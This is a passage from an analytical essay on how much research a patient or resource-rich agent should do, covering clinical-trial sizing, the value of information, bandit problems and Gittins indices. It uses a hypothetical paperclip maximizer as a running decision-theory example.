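Because λ applies to each patient, *N\** is roughly the number of patients a year multiplied by the effective horizon in years. With 10 patients a year and a discount rate of 5%, *N\** is about 200, and in the simplest example the best trial has 14 patients. Lowering the discount rate to 1% raises the best trial size to 32, and having 1,000 patients a year at 5% raises it to 141. The multiplication rule therefore gives the value of a particular finding, but the amount of evidence worth collecting grows only as the square root of the same product. An agent should double its research on a given question only if it becomes four times as patient or controls four times as much.

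The square-root rule also holds in more realistic examples, such as a trial of a vaccine against the bacterium Hib for Navajo infants. About 5,400 Navajo children are born each year, so a decision that stands for 20 years affects 108,000 of them. The best trial gives the vaccine to 3,162 children and a placebo to 1,585, together about 4.4% of the population. If the population were ten times larger, the trial should grow to about 15,000 children, or 1.4% of the population. The exact size hardly matters, because using the approximate formula adds nearly 900 children to the best trial but raises the expected number of Hib cases only from 416.9 to 417.4.

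Besides affecting patients' health, trials cost money, and the expense can rule out research altogether. In *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, Pearce, Hee and colleagues (2018) considered a trial for severe haemophilia A, an inherited bleeding disorder. It would compare treating bleeds as they occur with a preventive treatment that is probably better but costs about $61,000 more per patient. They assumed 200 new patients a year for 20 years, and a fixed trial cost of $1 million plus $5,000 for each patient enrolled.

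The best trial had 46 patients and an expected net benefit of $141 million. It was barely worth running, because approving the preventive treatment at once, with no trial, would have yielded about $140 million. A trial designed by the usual statistical conventions would have needed 268 patients and yielded only $109 million, partly because of delay. The model assumes that only a fifth of new patients join the trial and that the others stay on the old treatment until the trial ends. That would take nearly seven years with 268 patients and about fourteen months with 46. The conventional design also requires much stronger proof before it allows a treatment that was already likely to be worthwhile.

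Pearce and colleagues found that with fewer than about 3,000 patients in all, it was best not to run a trial. Above that number, the best trial size grew roughly as the square root of the population. An agent whose stakes increase may therefore study its existing questions in more depth and also take up questions it used to leave alone. The square root describes only the added depth, so total research could grow faster than the square root if the higher stakes make many new questions worth studying.

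The theorem also requires that patients do no better in the trial than they would outside it on the best treatment. Stallard and colleagues observe that otherwise the best design would be to continue the trial forever. An agent that enjoyed research for its own sake could likewise do best by never stopping, because each further experiment might be worth more to it than acting on the results. For an agent that values knowledge only as a means, experiments use time or resources it could put toward its goal, so at some point it should stop.

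### Does discounting bring expansion or research to an end?

Under the multiplication rule, a steep discount rate makes a discovery worth much less. But Bostrom argues in note 17 that steep discounting would not end expansion, even for an agent that discounts the future exponentially and whose resources can grow only polynomially (like a fixed power of time) because nothing travels faster than light. In present terms, a probe launched 100 million years from now would bring such an agent almost nothing, but the resources spent on it would also be worth almost nothing.

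We can check this with a formula. Suppose a project starts *t* years from now, costs *K*, and pays back *B* after a further *L* years. Its present worth is

e^(−rt) × (B e^(−rL) − K)

The first factor shrinks as *t* grows but never becomes negative, so it cannot turn a good project into a bad one. Bostrom is therefore right that a late date is no reason to stop. If a probe is worth launching today, an identical probe is worth launching in 100 million years.

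Bostrom says the costs and benefits shrink alike "modulo a constant factor". That factor is the e^(−*rL*) in the brackets, which discounts the benefits for the delay before the probe produces them. The agent should launch the probe only if *B*/*K* is greater than e^(*rL*). This condition is easy to meet between neighbouring stars. If the journey and the building work take five years and the discount rate is 5%, the probe has to bring back only 28% more than it cost.

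Discounting can end an agent's expansion because a gap is too wide, such as the gap between galaxies, rather than because the date is too late. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. Even at a discount rate of 0.01% a year, a probe sent there would have to return more than 10¹⁰⁸ times the resources spent on it, and no galaxy contains that much. An agent with this discount rate might fill its own galaxy and then stop at the edge, unless it found stepping stones on the way. The return required for each step is therefore constant only if the gaps are equal, and Bostrom notes elsewhere that matter is spread very unevenly.

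The same formula applies to research, where *K* is the cost of a study and *B* is the value of its results when they arrive. If a study is worth starting today, an equally promising one is worth starting in a million years. The discount rate still determines which studies are worth doing, and it counts most heavily against those whose benefits come long after their costs.

As an agent expands, more studies may become worth running. The 5% machine should refuse the test of method B while it processes 10 units a year, but should run it once it has grown to 25. At about 550,000 units a year, it should also start the version that takes 200 years. As long as the agent's stakes keep growing and the resources a study needs do not, discounting only postpones research that has some lasting gain per unit. An impatient agent might eventually do much of the research a patient one would do at the start,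 but waste a lot of ore in the meantime.

But research uses resources before it yields benefits, so if an agent's future is finite, research stops being worthwhile at some point before the end. A machine that processes 10 units a year and knows when its ore will run out should not give up 3,000 clips for the test in the final 50 years, even if it doesn't discount future clips. If it processed 1,000 units a year, the test would be worth running until six months before the end.

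Research also differs from expansion because repeating it can stop adding value, a difference that no discount rate captures. The thousandth galaxy holds about as much matter as the first, so Bostrom can reasonably treat each new probe as a repetition of the last. But once the machine has learned from the perfect test how good method B is, running the test again would gain it nothing, even if it had a galaxy of ore to process.

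## How quickly does the value of further evidence fall off?

Repeating a perfect test gains nothing, but most tests are imperfect, and repeating an imperfect test gives a more reliable answer. Suppose the machine can repeat the test of method B that is right 80% of the time, that the runs are independent, and that it has to decide in advance how many to do. It should then switch to B if more than half of the results favour B. The table compares the machine's expected gain with the 6 clips per unit that perfect information would bring.

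| Runs of the test | Expected gain per unit | Shortfall from perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.44 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 5.67 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 5.973 | 0.027 |
| 40 | 5.9998 | 0.0002 |

The first ten runs give the machine about 94% of what it could gain from knowing how good B is. Runs 21 to 40 together add less than 0.03 clips per unit.

Larger stakes do little to change this. If each run of the test uses resources that would have made 3,000 clips, a machine with 100,000 units should run it 14 times, and a machine with 100 million units should run it 42 times. The larger machine has a thousand times as much at stake but should do only three times as much research. It would use about 0.001% of its resources on research, compared with 0.42% for the smaller one.

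### Why misleading samples become rare

The same pattern holds for a very wide class of decisions. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, considered an agent that has finitely many actions to choose from and is unsure which of finitely many states the world is in. They proved that after *n* independent observations, when *n* is large, the agent's shortfall from perfect information is roughly

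c × ρⁿ/√n

Here *c* depends on the agent's beliefs and on what it stands to gain or lose, while ρ depends only on the kind of observation. (Strictly, the theorem leaves out simple yes-or-no tests. For these, *c* alternates between two values for odd and even numbers of runs, but the shortfall shrinks at the same rate.)

The number ρ measures how much the results expected in one state overlap with those expected in another, from 0 if every observation settles the question to 1 if observations carry no information. For a test that is right with probability *a* in either state, ρ is 2√(*a*(1 − *a*)). That is 0.8 for the 80% test, 0.98 for a test that is right 60% of the time and 0.2 for one that is right 99% of the time. Each further run multiplies the remaining shortfall by roughly ρ.

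To derive the formula, suppose that B is poor. After many runs the machine will nearly always know this, so it loses only when most of the results happen to favour B. When that happens, by far the most likely split is just over half. Any particular sequence of *n* results, half right and half wrong, has a probability of (0.8 × 0.2)^(*n*/2), or 0.4ⁿ. There are roughly 2ⁿ/√*n* such sequences, leaving out a constant factor. Multiplying the two gives 0.8ⁿ/√*n*, which is the formula with ρ = 0.8.

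The law of large numbers guarantees only that misleading samples become rare as evidence accumulates. Moscarini and Smith calculated how rare, using the theory of large deviations, which gives the probabilities of such extreme samples. They also showed that when there are more than two possible states, the two hardest to tell apart eventually determine the whole shortfall, whatever the agent believes and wants, because mistakes about the other states become rare faster.

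An agent should keep buying observations until the next one adds less than its price. Since the value of each observation falls by a roughly constant factor, the number worth buying grows only as the logarithm of the stakes divided by the price:

n ≈ ln(stakes/price) / ln(1/ρ)

A thousandfold rise in the stakes therefore adds about ln(1,000)/ln(1/ρ) observations. That is about 340 runs of a test that is right 60% of the time, 31 runs of the 80% test, and four runs of a test that is right 99% of the time. The effect of √*n* lowers these numbers slightly, which is why the larger machine needed 28 more runs of the 80% test than the smaller one, rather than 31. So when tests are cheap, better tests reduce the amount of testing worth doing, as Moscarini and Smith point out.

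### Close calls and changing decisions

This theorem is the strongest mathematical argument that the value of evidence falls off quickly. It relies on a clear gap between the possible states. Method B yields either 120 clips or 70, and a few dozen runs are enough to tell which. If the yield could be any number in between, it might be 100.001, and the machine would need an enormous number of runs to distinguish that from method A's 100.

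The smaller the gap between the possible states, the more evidence a rise in the stakes calls for. Suppose one medical treatment is known to work 50% of the time, and another works either 50% or 60% of the time. A thousandfold rise in the stakes then adds about 1,400 patients to the trial. If the second treatment instead works either 50% or 51% of the time, the same rise adds about 138,000. When the success rate can be anything, two possible rates can be arbitrarily close, and the shortfall shrinks only as 1/*n*. The best trial therefore grows as the square root of the population instead of the logarithm, as Stallard and colleagues found. *Test & Roll* (2018) derives the same square-root rule for firms that try out two versions of an advertisement or web page on some of their customers before choosing one for the rest.

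The value of evidence still falls off in these cases, only more slowly.

Moscarini and Smith mention another limit on their result. Mammen (1986), in *The Statistical Information Contained in Additional Observations*, asked how much additional observations could be worth in the decision that would benefit most from them. The maximum value of one more observation falls only in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number already made. It falls only as 1/√*n* for some unknowns that no fixed number of quantities can describe, such as the complete shape of a distribution.

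These results are consistent because Moscarini and Smith keep the decision fixed as evidence accumulates, while Mammen's worst case uses a new decision for each *n*, balanced so finely that the next observation still matters. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a single decision can gain at most 2 from any amount of evidence, so the *n*th observation can't be worth 1/*n* to it for every *n*, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. So Moscarini and Smith's result applies to an agent that makes one choice and repeats it forever, while Mammen's may be closer to the situation of an agent that keeps facing new choices, each depending on a smaller difference than the last.

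### A melanoma trial with 1,939 patients

Real trials often continue well into the flat part of the curve. One large trial, MSLT-II, enrolled patients whose melanoma (a skin cancer) had reached a lymph node. Surgeons removed the remaining nearby lymph nodes from 971 patients, while doctors only monitored the nodes of another 968 by ultrasound. The investigators chose these numbers to have an 83% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in three-year survival.

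*Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) recalculates the size with a method based on one that the economists Manski and Tetenov proposed in 2016. The investigators had accepted a 17% risk of missing a five-point difference, which is an average loss of 0.17 × 5, or 0.85 points. The recalculation scores survival as 1 and death as 0, and subtracts 0.2 if a patient develops lymphedema, a chronic swelling that the surgery can cause. It finds that 244 patients in each group, about a quarter of the number enrolled, would keep the average loss from choosing the wrong treatment down to 0.85 points, whatever the true effects of the two treatments.

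The other 1,451 patients may still have been worth enrolling if the trial guides treatment for enough later patients. The worst-case loss shrinks as 1/√*n*, because some true difference is always just small enough for the trial to miss. If doctors choose the treatment with the better average result, four times as many patients should therefore halve the worst-case loss, to about 0.43 points. That improvement is worth at most about four lives among 1,000 later patients, but it could be worth more than 4,000 among a million.

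### When the first evidence is worth nothing

The value of further evidence can rise before it falls. In the table at the beginning, the first run of the 80% test adds 0.6 clips per unit, and the second adds 2.4. With a test that is right 75% of the time, a single run is worth nothing, but a pair of runs is worth about 2.06 clips per unit, because two favourable results raise the machine's confidence in B from 30% to 79%.

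If each test uses up 3,000 clips, a machine that has to fix the number of tests in advance should run none when it has fewer than about 3,000 units. Just above that number it should run two, and it should never run exactly one.

In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a theorem that explains such jumps. Under conditions that look mild, the marginal value of information starts at zero, so if more information is worth something, its value must rise at an increasing rate over some range.

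The conditions are stronger than they look. Chade and Schlee divide them into conditions on the agent and on the information. The agent must start with a single best action, and that action must stay the same or change only gradually as the agent's beliefs change. The information must also arrive gradually, so that a little of it changes the agent's beliefs only a little.

Either condition can fail. If an agent is exactly undecided between two actions, even the slightest hint has value because it is enough to break the tie. A test may also show nothing most of the time but occasionally reveal the truth outright. An hour of such testing brings a small chance of certainty, which can be worth the time.

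*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) uses the example of a person buying insurance to illustrate how the value of a small piece of evidence depends on her position. Suppose she is about to learn that her risk of a loss is a small amount ε higher or lower than she thought. If her risk is well below the level at which she would insure, the news cannot change her decision and is worth nothing. If she already has a policy, she will adjust her cover slightly, and the news is worth an amount proportional to ε². If she is exactly undecided about whether to insure, the news is worth an amount proportional to ε, which is much larger than ε² when ε is small.

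An agent that designs its own experiments can sometimes avoid the worthless first stage. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) measures the amount of information by how far it moves the agent's beliefs on average, and assumes that the agent gets the most useful information of each amount. The first small amount then always has some value, and returns never increase, because the agent can divide a large experiment into smaller amounts by running it only with some probability. Instead of a weak test, the paperclip machine could take a one-in-ten chance of running the perfect test, which is worth 0.6 clips per unit. If the agent instead gets the least useful information of each amount, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

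Whitmeyer's result makes the threshold look more like a practical obstacle than a law about information. The obstacle is still common, because an agent can't build a tenth of a telescope and can't always buy a chance at a whole one instead. Set-up costs have a similar effect, as in the haemophilia trial that Pearce and colleagues found not worth running for small populations.

Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005), in *The Demand for Information*, model an agent who watches a noisy stream of evidence about which of two states the world is in. The value of a little more evidence is zero at first, rises to a peak and then falls exponentially. As the price of evidence rises, the agent buys less, until at some price its demand drops abruptly to zero. On average, the smallest purchase worth making costs more than 2.5% of what is at stake. The research share can therefore jump from nothing to a few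 per cent when the stakes become large enough to justify buying evidence, and then decline as the stakes grow further.

### Four returns curves

So far the agent has been collecting evidence about a fixed set of options. Research can also reveal new options and keep increasing what the agent gets from each unit of resource. Moscarini and Smith's assumptions rule this out, because finitely many states and actions allow only finitely many payoffs, so there is a maximum payoff.

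Chade and Schlee give an example in which the value of evidence has no ceiling. An agent chooses the scale of a project that either has no drawbacks or has costs that rise with the square of its size. The agent chooses a larger project when it is surer that there are no drawbacks, and the value of evidence grows faster and faster with the number of observations. The case is artificial, but it shows that the argument for a quick fall depends heavily on the ceiling.

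To compare the possibilities, let *V*(*k*) be the yield that an agent gets from each unit of resource after it has spent *k* units on research. If the agent has *N* units in all and doesn't discount the future, its total result is

(N − k) × V(k)

Spending one more unit on research means giving up the yield of that unit, *V*(*k*). In return, the yield of each of the other *N* − *k* units rises by *V*′(*k*), the slope of the curve. The agent has done the right amount of research when the loss and the gain are equal:

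V(k) = (N − k) × V′(k)

The best amount of research now depends on the shape of *V*.

Suppose the yield approaches a ceiling exponentially, as it does in Moscarini and Smith's theorem apart from the factor of √*n*. With *V*(*k*) = 1 − e^(−*k*), the condition becomes e^*k* = *N* − *k* + 1. For large *N*, the best *k* is about ln *N*, so squaring the agent's resources only doubles the research it should do.

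If the yield approaches the ceiling as 1/*k*, the agent should gather much more evidence. The square-root rule for clinical trials comes from a yield of this shape. With *V*(*k*) = 1 − 1/*k*, the slope is 1/*k*², and the condition becomes *k*² − *k* = *N* − *k*, so the best *k* is exactly √*N*.

If the yield is logarithmic, *V*(*k*) = ln *k*, it has no ceiling, and every tenfold increase in research adds the same amount. The slope is 1/*k*, so the condition is *k* ln *k* = *N* − *k*, which gives *k* = *N*/(1 + ln *k*), or roughly *N*/ln *N* for very large *N*. The research share falls as the agent's resources grow, but extremely slowly.

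With a power curve, *V*(*k*) = *k*^β, every tenfold increase in research multiplies the yield by the same factor, 10^β. The slope is β*k*^(β − 1), and the condition reduces to *k* = β(*N* − *k*). The best *k* is then *N* × β/(1 + β), a fixed share of the agent's resources however large they are. The share is a third if β is 0.5 and a half if β is 1.

The table applies the formulas above, unchanged, to an agent with 10¹² units and one with 10²⁴. It uses β = 0.1, so ten times as much research raises the yield by about 26%.

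| Yield per unit after *k* units of research | Best *k* when *N* = 10¹² | Research share | Best *k* when *N* = 10²⁴ | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−*k*) | 28 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 55 | 5.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 1 − 1/*k* | 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| ln *k* | 3.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3.9% | 1.9 × 10²² | 1.9% |
| *k*^0.1 | 9.1 × 10¹⁰ | 9.1% | 9.1 × 10²² | 9.1% |

The agent with 10²⁴ units should spend 55 of them on research if the first curve is right, and more than 10²² if the last curve is right. In both cases the stakes and the agent's patience are the same, and it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. So large stakes alone don't determine how much research an agent should do. They multiply the value of the improvements still to be found, but how many there are depends on the returns curve.

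The curves also show that a larger agent can do more research than a smaller one while devoting a smaller share of its resources to it. On the 1/*k* curve, the larger agent does a million times as much research, but its share is a millionth of the smaller agent's. On the logarithmic curve, the share falls so slowly that it reaches 1% only when the agent has about 10⁴⁵ units. An agent on either of the last two curves would fit, in both amount and share, the picture of massive research drawn from Omohundro and Bostrom.

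The constants matter as well as the shapes of the curves. In the table, one unit of research removes 63% of the remaining shortfall on the exponential curve. If the subject is so difficult that this takes a billion units, the smaller agent should spend about 6.9 billion units on research, or 0.7% of what it has, and the larger one should spend about 35 billion. An agent may therefore need to do a very large amount of research even when the value of research falls quickly, provided that each step takes a lot of work. But on an exponential curve the amount doesn't keep pace with the stakes. Here it grows only fivefold while the stakes grow by a factor of a trillion.

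An agent also can't safely assume that its research yield will keep following the same curve. Suppose the yield grows as *k*^0.1 until the agent has spent 10¹⁵ units on research, then stops growing because nothing useful is left to discover. The agent with 10¹² units would never get near that point, so it should spend 9.1% of its resources on research, as it would if the curve never flattened. The agent with 10²⁴ units should spend 10¹⁵, which is a billionth of what it has. The larger agent's research share therefore depends on how far useful discoveries extend beyond the smaller agent's reach, and the smaller agent couldn't tell from its own results whether the curve ever flattens.

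## Would a patient agent ever stop exploring?

On each of the four returns curves, the agent does a certain amount of research and then spends the rest of its resources on its goal. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes what this would look like for a paperclip maximizer.

The post is mainly about people, who tire of a video game level once it has nothing left to teach them, even if the colours change slightly each time. Boredom may have evolved because it made us explore, but Yudkowsky thinks we now want novelty for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't, and would use some resources to look for better ways of making clips and harvesting stars, and the rest to harvest and manufacture. Early on it would put a great deal into preparation, and it might not make any clips until it had been harvesting for a long time. As the search for improvements yielded less, it would shift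 resources from searching to production, repeating the best method it knew.

Yudkowsky wonders whether people grow more tolerant of repetition with age because further discoveries are worth less to them and because they have less time left to use what they find. An agent with an endless future never runs short of time, so it will stop exploring only if it expects further discoveries to be worth too little.

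An essay at If Anyone Builds It describes a cheesecake eater that follows the same pattern, using up one galaxy out of a billion on recipe tests. The essay assumes that a recipe's tastiness is hard to calculate in advance but stays the same once the agent has learned it, and that the agent has no preference for variety. It also assumes very steep diminishing returns. Testing with a second galaxy would use up about a billionth of all the cheesecake, so the agent should stop after one only if the second would improve the taste by less than about one part in a billion.

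Suppose instead that the best recipe found after testing with *k* galaxies falls short of perfection by 1%/*k*. The agent should then use about 3,200 galaxies (√(0.01 × 10⁹)) on testing. That is thousands of times more research than in the essay, but only about 0.0003% of the agent's resources.

### Is boredom useful to any agent?

In the comments on *In Praise of Boredom*, Tim Tyler objected that boredom is useful to agents with almost any goal. By boredom he meant a tendency not to keep searching the same place, which any efficient explorer needs while most possibilities remain unexplored. In his view, Yudkowsky's maximizer seems immune to boredom only because it has already finished its search. Tyler added elsewhere that learning how to expand through a galaxy would take a very long time because the experiments would have to be so large.

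In recorded remarks that Tyler quoted in 2011, Yudkowsky replied that there is indeed a best way to balance exploration and exploitation, and that agents with different goals would converge on it. But he thought it would lead to a future that humans would find boring and worthless. Tyler complained that Yudkowsky asserted this without much argument.

They agree that an efficient agent avoids pointless repetition while searching, but disagree about whether the search would end and how soon. Mathematicians have studied a simplified version of this question since the 1930s.

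### An untried option against a known one

The simplified version is a textbook case called the bandit problem, after the one-armed bandits in casinos. Suppose the player has two levers and knows that one pays out 60% of the time. She has never tried the other, and thinks its payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. She therefore expects it to pay out 50% of the time, and if she had only one pull left, she should choose the known lever.

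With more pulls to come, she might do better to try the other lever, because she can keep using it if it pays well and drop it if it doesn't. The Gittins index measures how much this possibility is worth. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) defines it as the payout rate at which a known lever would be exactly as good a choice as the uncertain one.

We can estimate the index by considering a simple plan. The player tries the new lever once, keeps it forever if it pays out, and otherwise returns to the known lever forever. A success would raise her estimate of the new lever's payout rate to 2/3. If her discount factor is γ and the known lever's payout rate is λ, the plan is worth

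1/2 + γ/(1 − γ) × (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × λ)

Pulling the known lever forever is worth λ/(1 − γ). This equals the value of trying the unknown lever once and then committing to whichever lever looks better when λ is about 0.556 for a discount factor of 0.5, and about 0.636 for a discount factor of 0.9. The true index is higher because the player can also change her mind later. The table gives the true index, based on the figures in Katehakis and Derman (1985), *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*.

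| Record of the uncertain lever | Expected payout rate | Index at a discount factor of 0.5 | Index at a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tried | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 1 failure | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1 success | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 1 success, 2 failures | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 9 successes, 9 failures | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 99 successes, 99 failures | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

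The index exceeds the expected payout rate by the value of the chance to learn. This excess is larger for the more patient player, and it almost disappears once she has a long record of payouts.

A player with a discount factor of 0.5 should never try the new lever, because its index of 0.56 is below the known lever's 0.60. With a factor of 0.9, she should try it. But if it fails the first time, its index drops to 0.50, and she should go back to the known lever and stay there. As Edwards points out, once the known lever is the best choice, it remains so forever. She learns nothing from pulling it, so she faces the same choice next time.

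In 1974, Gittins and David Jones proved that the index also solves the problem with many uncertain levers. The player should work out each lever's index from its own record and always pull the lever with the highest index. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, call this a landmark because the problem was reputed to be extremely hard. The proof requires a constant discount factor and an endless future. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) shows that the index rule is not exactly optimal for an undiscounted player with a fixed number of pulls, although in small trials with two levers it behaved almost identically to the best rule.

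### Settling forever on the worse option

Suppose the untried lever in fact pays out 80% of the time. It still fails on the first pull one time in five, and the player with a discount factor of 0.9 then abandons it forever. She also abandons it after other unlucky runs, such as a success followed by two failures. Altogether, her chance of ending up with the worse lever for good is more than one in four. Her strategy is still the best available, because learning more would mean giving up too many payouts in the near future.

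The economist Michael Rothschild proved a general result of this kind in 1974. He considered a shop that can charge one of several prices and doesn't know how many customers will buy at each. If the shop discounts future profits and follows the best possible policy, it has some chance of settling forever on the wrong price. Two identical shops could settle on different prices because their early customers happened to behave differently.

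Optimal learning can therefore leave an agent with far less knowledge than a scientist would want. In simulated clinical trials, Villar and colleagues found that bandit rules gave more patients the better treatment than standard designs did, but were severely limited in detecting which treatment was better.

Even an agent with a limitless supply of new options may stop exploring. Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram proved in 1992 that whenever an optimal discounting player chooses a lever, there is some chance that she will choose it forever after, even if she has infinitely many levers.

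Suppose she has a discount factor of 0.9 and an endless row of untried levers like the one in the example. Each untried lever has an index of about 0.70, so she keeps pulling her current lever as long as its index stays above that. Each new lever has the same chance of its index never falling below that level, so she is certain to eventually find one that she never gives up. That lever might pay out 75% of the time, even though a tenth of the untried levers pay out more than 90% of the time.

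This is a serious problem for Tyler's objection. An agent can have good reason to stop exploring when it has seen almost none of the search space. But the argument assumes that later levers are no better on average than earlier ones. If each discovery made better discoveries possible, the agent might have reason to continue much longer.

### What happens as patience increases

A more patient player demands more evidence before she gives up. Goodman (2009), in *Lecture 5*, gives the example of a lever known to pay out half the time and many less familiar levers, each with an expected payout rate of one third. With a discount factor of 0.999, the player should spend some time on the unfamiliar levers. Each has a 1% chance of paying out more than 90% of the time, so there is almost certainly at least one that is much better than the familiar lever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the index of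 each unfamiliar lever is only about 0.50, so she has almost no reason to try them.

In the earlier example, we can find an upper limit on how many failures a player should tolerate before returning to the 60% lever. Suppose one more pull would reveal the uncertain lever's true payout rate, as Edwards does to get an upper bound on the index. After *k* failures and no successes, knowing that rate would be worth 0.4^(*k* + 2)/(*k* + 2) per period. If even this isn't enough to justify another pull, she should certainly quit.

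| Effective horizon | Most failures in a row before she quits | Chance that an 80% lever fails this many times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 periods | 1 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 periods | 3 | 1 in 125 |
| 1 million periods | 11 | 1 in 49 million |

The last column shows the smallest possible chance that she permanently abandons the better lever. That chance stays above zero as long as she discounts the future at all.

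But the chance of settling on a clearly worse lever shrinks towards zero as her discount factor approaches 1. She could pull each lever a thousand times and then keep the one with the better record. This test nearly always identifies the better lever, unless the two are almost equal, and if her horizon is long enough, the reward she loses during the test is tiny compared with her total. The optimal strategy must do at least as well on average, so it can't often leave her with a clearly worse lever.

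Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, examined how the index behaves as an agent becomes very patient. If an option's results follow a bell curve, its index approaches the value that the agent thinks the option's true average has only a 1 − γ chance of exceeding. An agent with an effective horizon of a million periods thus judges each option by its one-in-a-million best case, about 4.8 standard deviations above the agent's estimate. With a horizon of a trillion periods, the figure is about 7.0.

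The uncertainty in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the agent whose horizon is a million times longer should try a disappointing option only a little more than twice as many times before rejecting it.

An agent that doesn't discount the future might instead care about its average result over an endless future. Villar and colleagues note that a rule can guarantee the best possible average, whatever the true payout rates, only if it tries every option infinitely often. An agent that stops trying an option might be rejecting the best one because of an unlucky run.

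Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins calculated in 1985 how much exploration this takes. A player whose rule performs well whatever the true payout rates must pull a worse lever a number of times that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of her total pulls. If the best lever pays out 60% of the time and another pays out 50%, she must pull the worse one about 680 times in the first million pulls and about 1,350 times in the first trillion. She never stops exploring, but the share of her pulls that goes to exploration approaches zero.

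The Gittins index with a fixed discount factor doesn't produce this behaviour, since it lets the player settle permanently on one option. In *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, Gutin and Farias show that a version whose discount factor rises over time matches Lai and Robbins's limit. Their player becomes more patient as she goes on, so she keeps returning to options she would otherwise have abandoned.

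### A world that keeps changing

Gittins's theorem also assumes that levers don't change while nobody is pulling them. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, list this among the features that make the problem solvable, and note that the index rule may not be optimal without it. If unused levers can change, what the agent knows about them goes out of date, and it may have reason to keep checking them.

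Suppose the paperclip machine processes 1,000 units of ore a year and makes 100 clips from each. Every year there is a 1% chance that the ore changes so that another method yields 20 more clips per unit. The machine can detect this only with a test that uses up 3,000 clips' worth of resources. If it tests every τ years, the tests use up 3,000/τ clips a year. A change goes unnoticed for τ/2 years on average, so the machine also loses an average of 0.01 × 20,000 × τ/2, or 100τ, clips a year. The total is smallest when τ is √30, or about five and a half years.

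The machine should then test forever, using about 0.55% of its output. A machine that processes a hundred times as much ore should test ten times as often, using only about 0.055%.

A longer horizon means the machine keeps testing for longer, but it hardly changes how often the machine should test. The reason to test this year instead of next is that the machine might lose clips in between, and those clips matter about equally whether it looks ahead a thousand years or a million.

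This kind of exploration is closer to routine inspection than to open-ended science. The laws of physics do not appear to change, so a machine without rivals would mainly need to monitor local conditions, such as the quality of its ore. It would not need to test for changes it could predict.

### When waiting is always better

An agent that doesn't discount the future and can always improve its results by waiting faces a different problem. The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal person with a bottle of wine that gets better every year forever. Whenever she thinks of drinking it, she would do better to wait another year. But if she always waits, she never drinks it, which is the worst outcome.

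The paperclip machine would face the same difficulty if it had a fixed stock of ore, an endless future and research that took time but used up no ore. Suppose that after *t* years of research it can make 100 − 100/(*t* + 1) clips from each unit of ore. It would get 99 clips per unit if it stopped after 99 years, and 99.9 if it stopped after 999. No stopping time is best, but a machine that kept postponing production would make no clips.

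In this version the machine can get as close as it likes to 100 clips per unit, so it loses little by choosing a distant date and keeping to it. If the yield could grow without limit, some later date would always produce far more clips than the one it chose.

The machine can't solve the problem by predicting its own behaviour. If it expects to start production next year, it should wait until then, but if it expects never to start, it should start now. Whatever its plan, it will have reason to deviate in some year.

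In 2004, the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discussed a related case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She will be expelled from Eden only if she eats infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, eating any given piece makes her slightly better off, because a single piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. But if she follows this reasoning every time, she is expelled. They concluded that even a perfectly rational agent can need the ability to bind itself. Eve would do well if she could commit to stopping after a million pieces, although a million and one would be slightly better.

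An agent with an endless supply of ore may not need to commit itself, because it could keep learning forever without giving up production. It could do research in years 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and make clips in all the others. In the first million years it would spend only 20 on research. Another year of research might always seem worth doing before starting production, since any permanent improvement would eventually outweigh the clips lost in one year, but the agent can do that research after production has begun.

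With a fixed stock, the problem disappears if the machine discounts the future enough. If its yearly discount rate is *r*, it should stop researching when its yield is growing by less than *r* a year. With the yield above, that happens after about 9.5 years at a rate of 1%, and about 1,000 years at a rate of one in a million. If the yield instead grows as *t*^0.1, with no ceiling, the machine should stop after 0.1/*r* years, which is 10 years at the higher rate and 100,000 at the lower one. Discounting fails to solve the problem only if the yield keeps growing by at least *r* a year.

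A constant yearly chance of losing the ore has the same effect as discounting. A known final date also removes the problem, because the machine has to use the ore before then. So does a yield that reaches its maximum after a finite time, since further waiting would gain nothing. If research uses up ore, as in the four returns curves, a machine with a finite stock can't continue forever without using up all the ore that the research was supposed to improve.

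## Do science and technology run out of useful discoveries?

Scientists find new methods as well as test known ones, so the returns to further research depend on how good the undiscovered methods are and how hard they are to find.

### Discovery as a series of draws

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) treats research as repeated sampling. Each attempt produces a technique whose efficiency is drawn from a probability distribution, and producers use the best technique found so far. Kortum wanted to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold.

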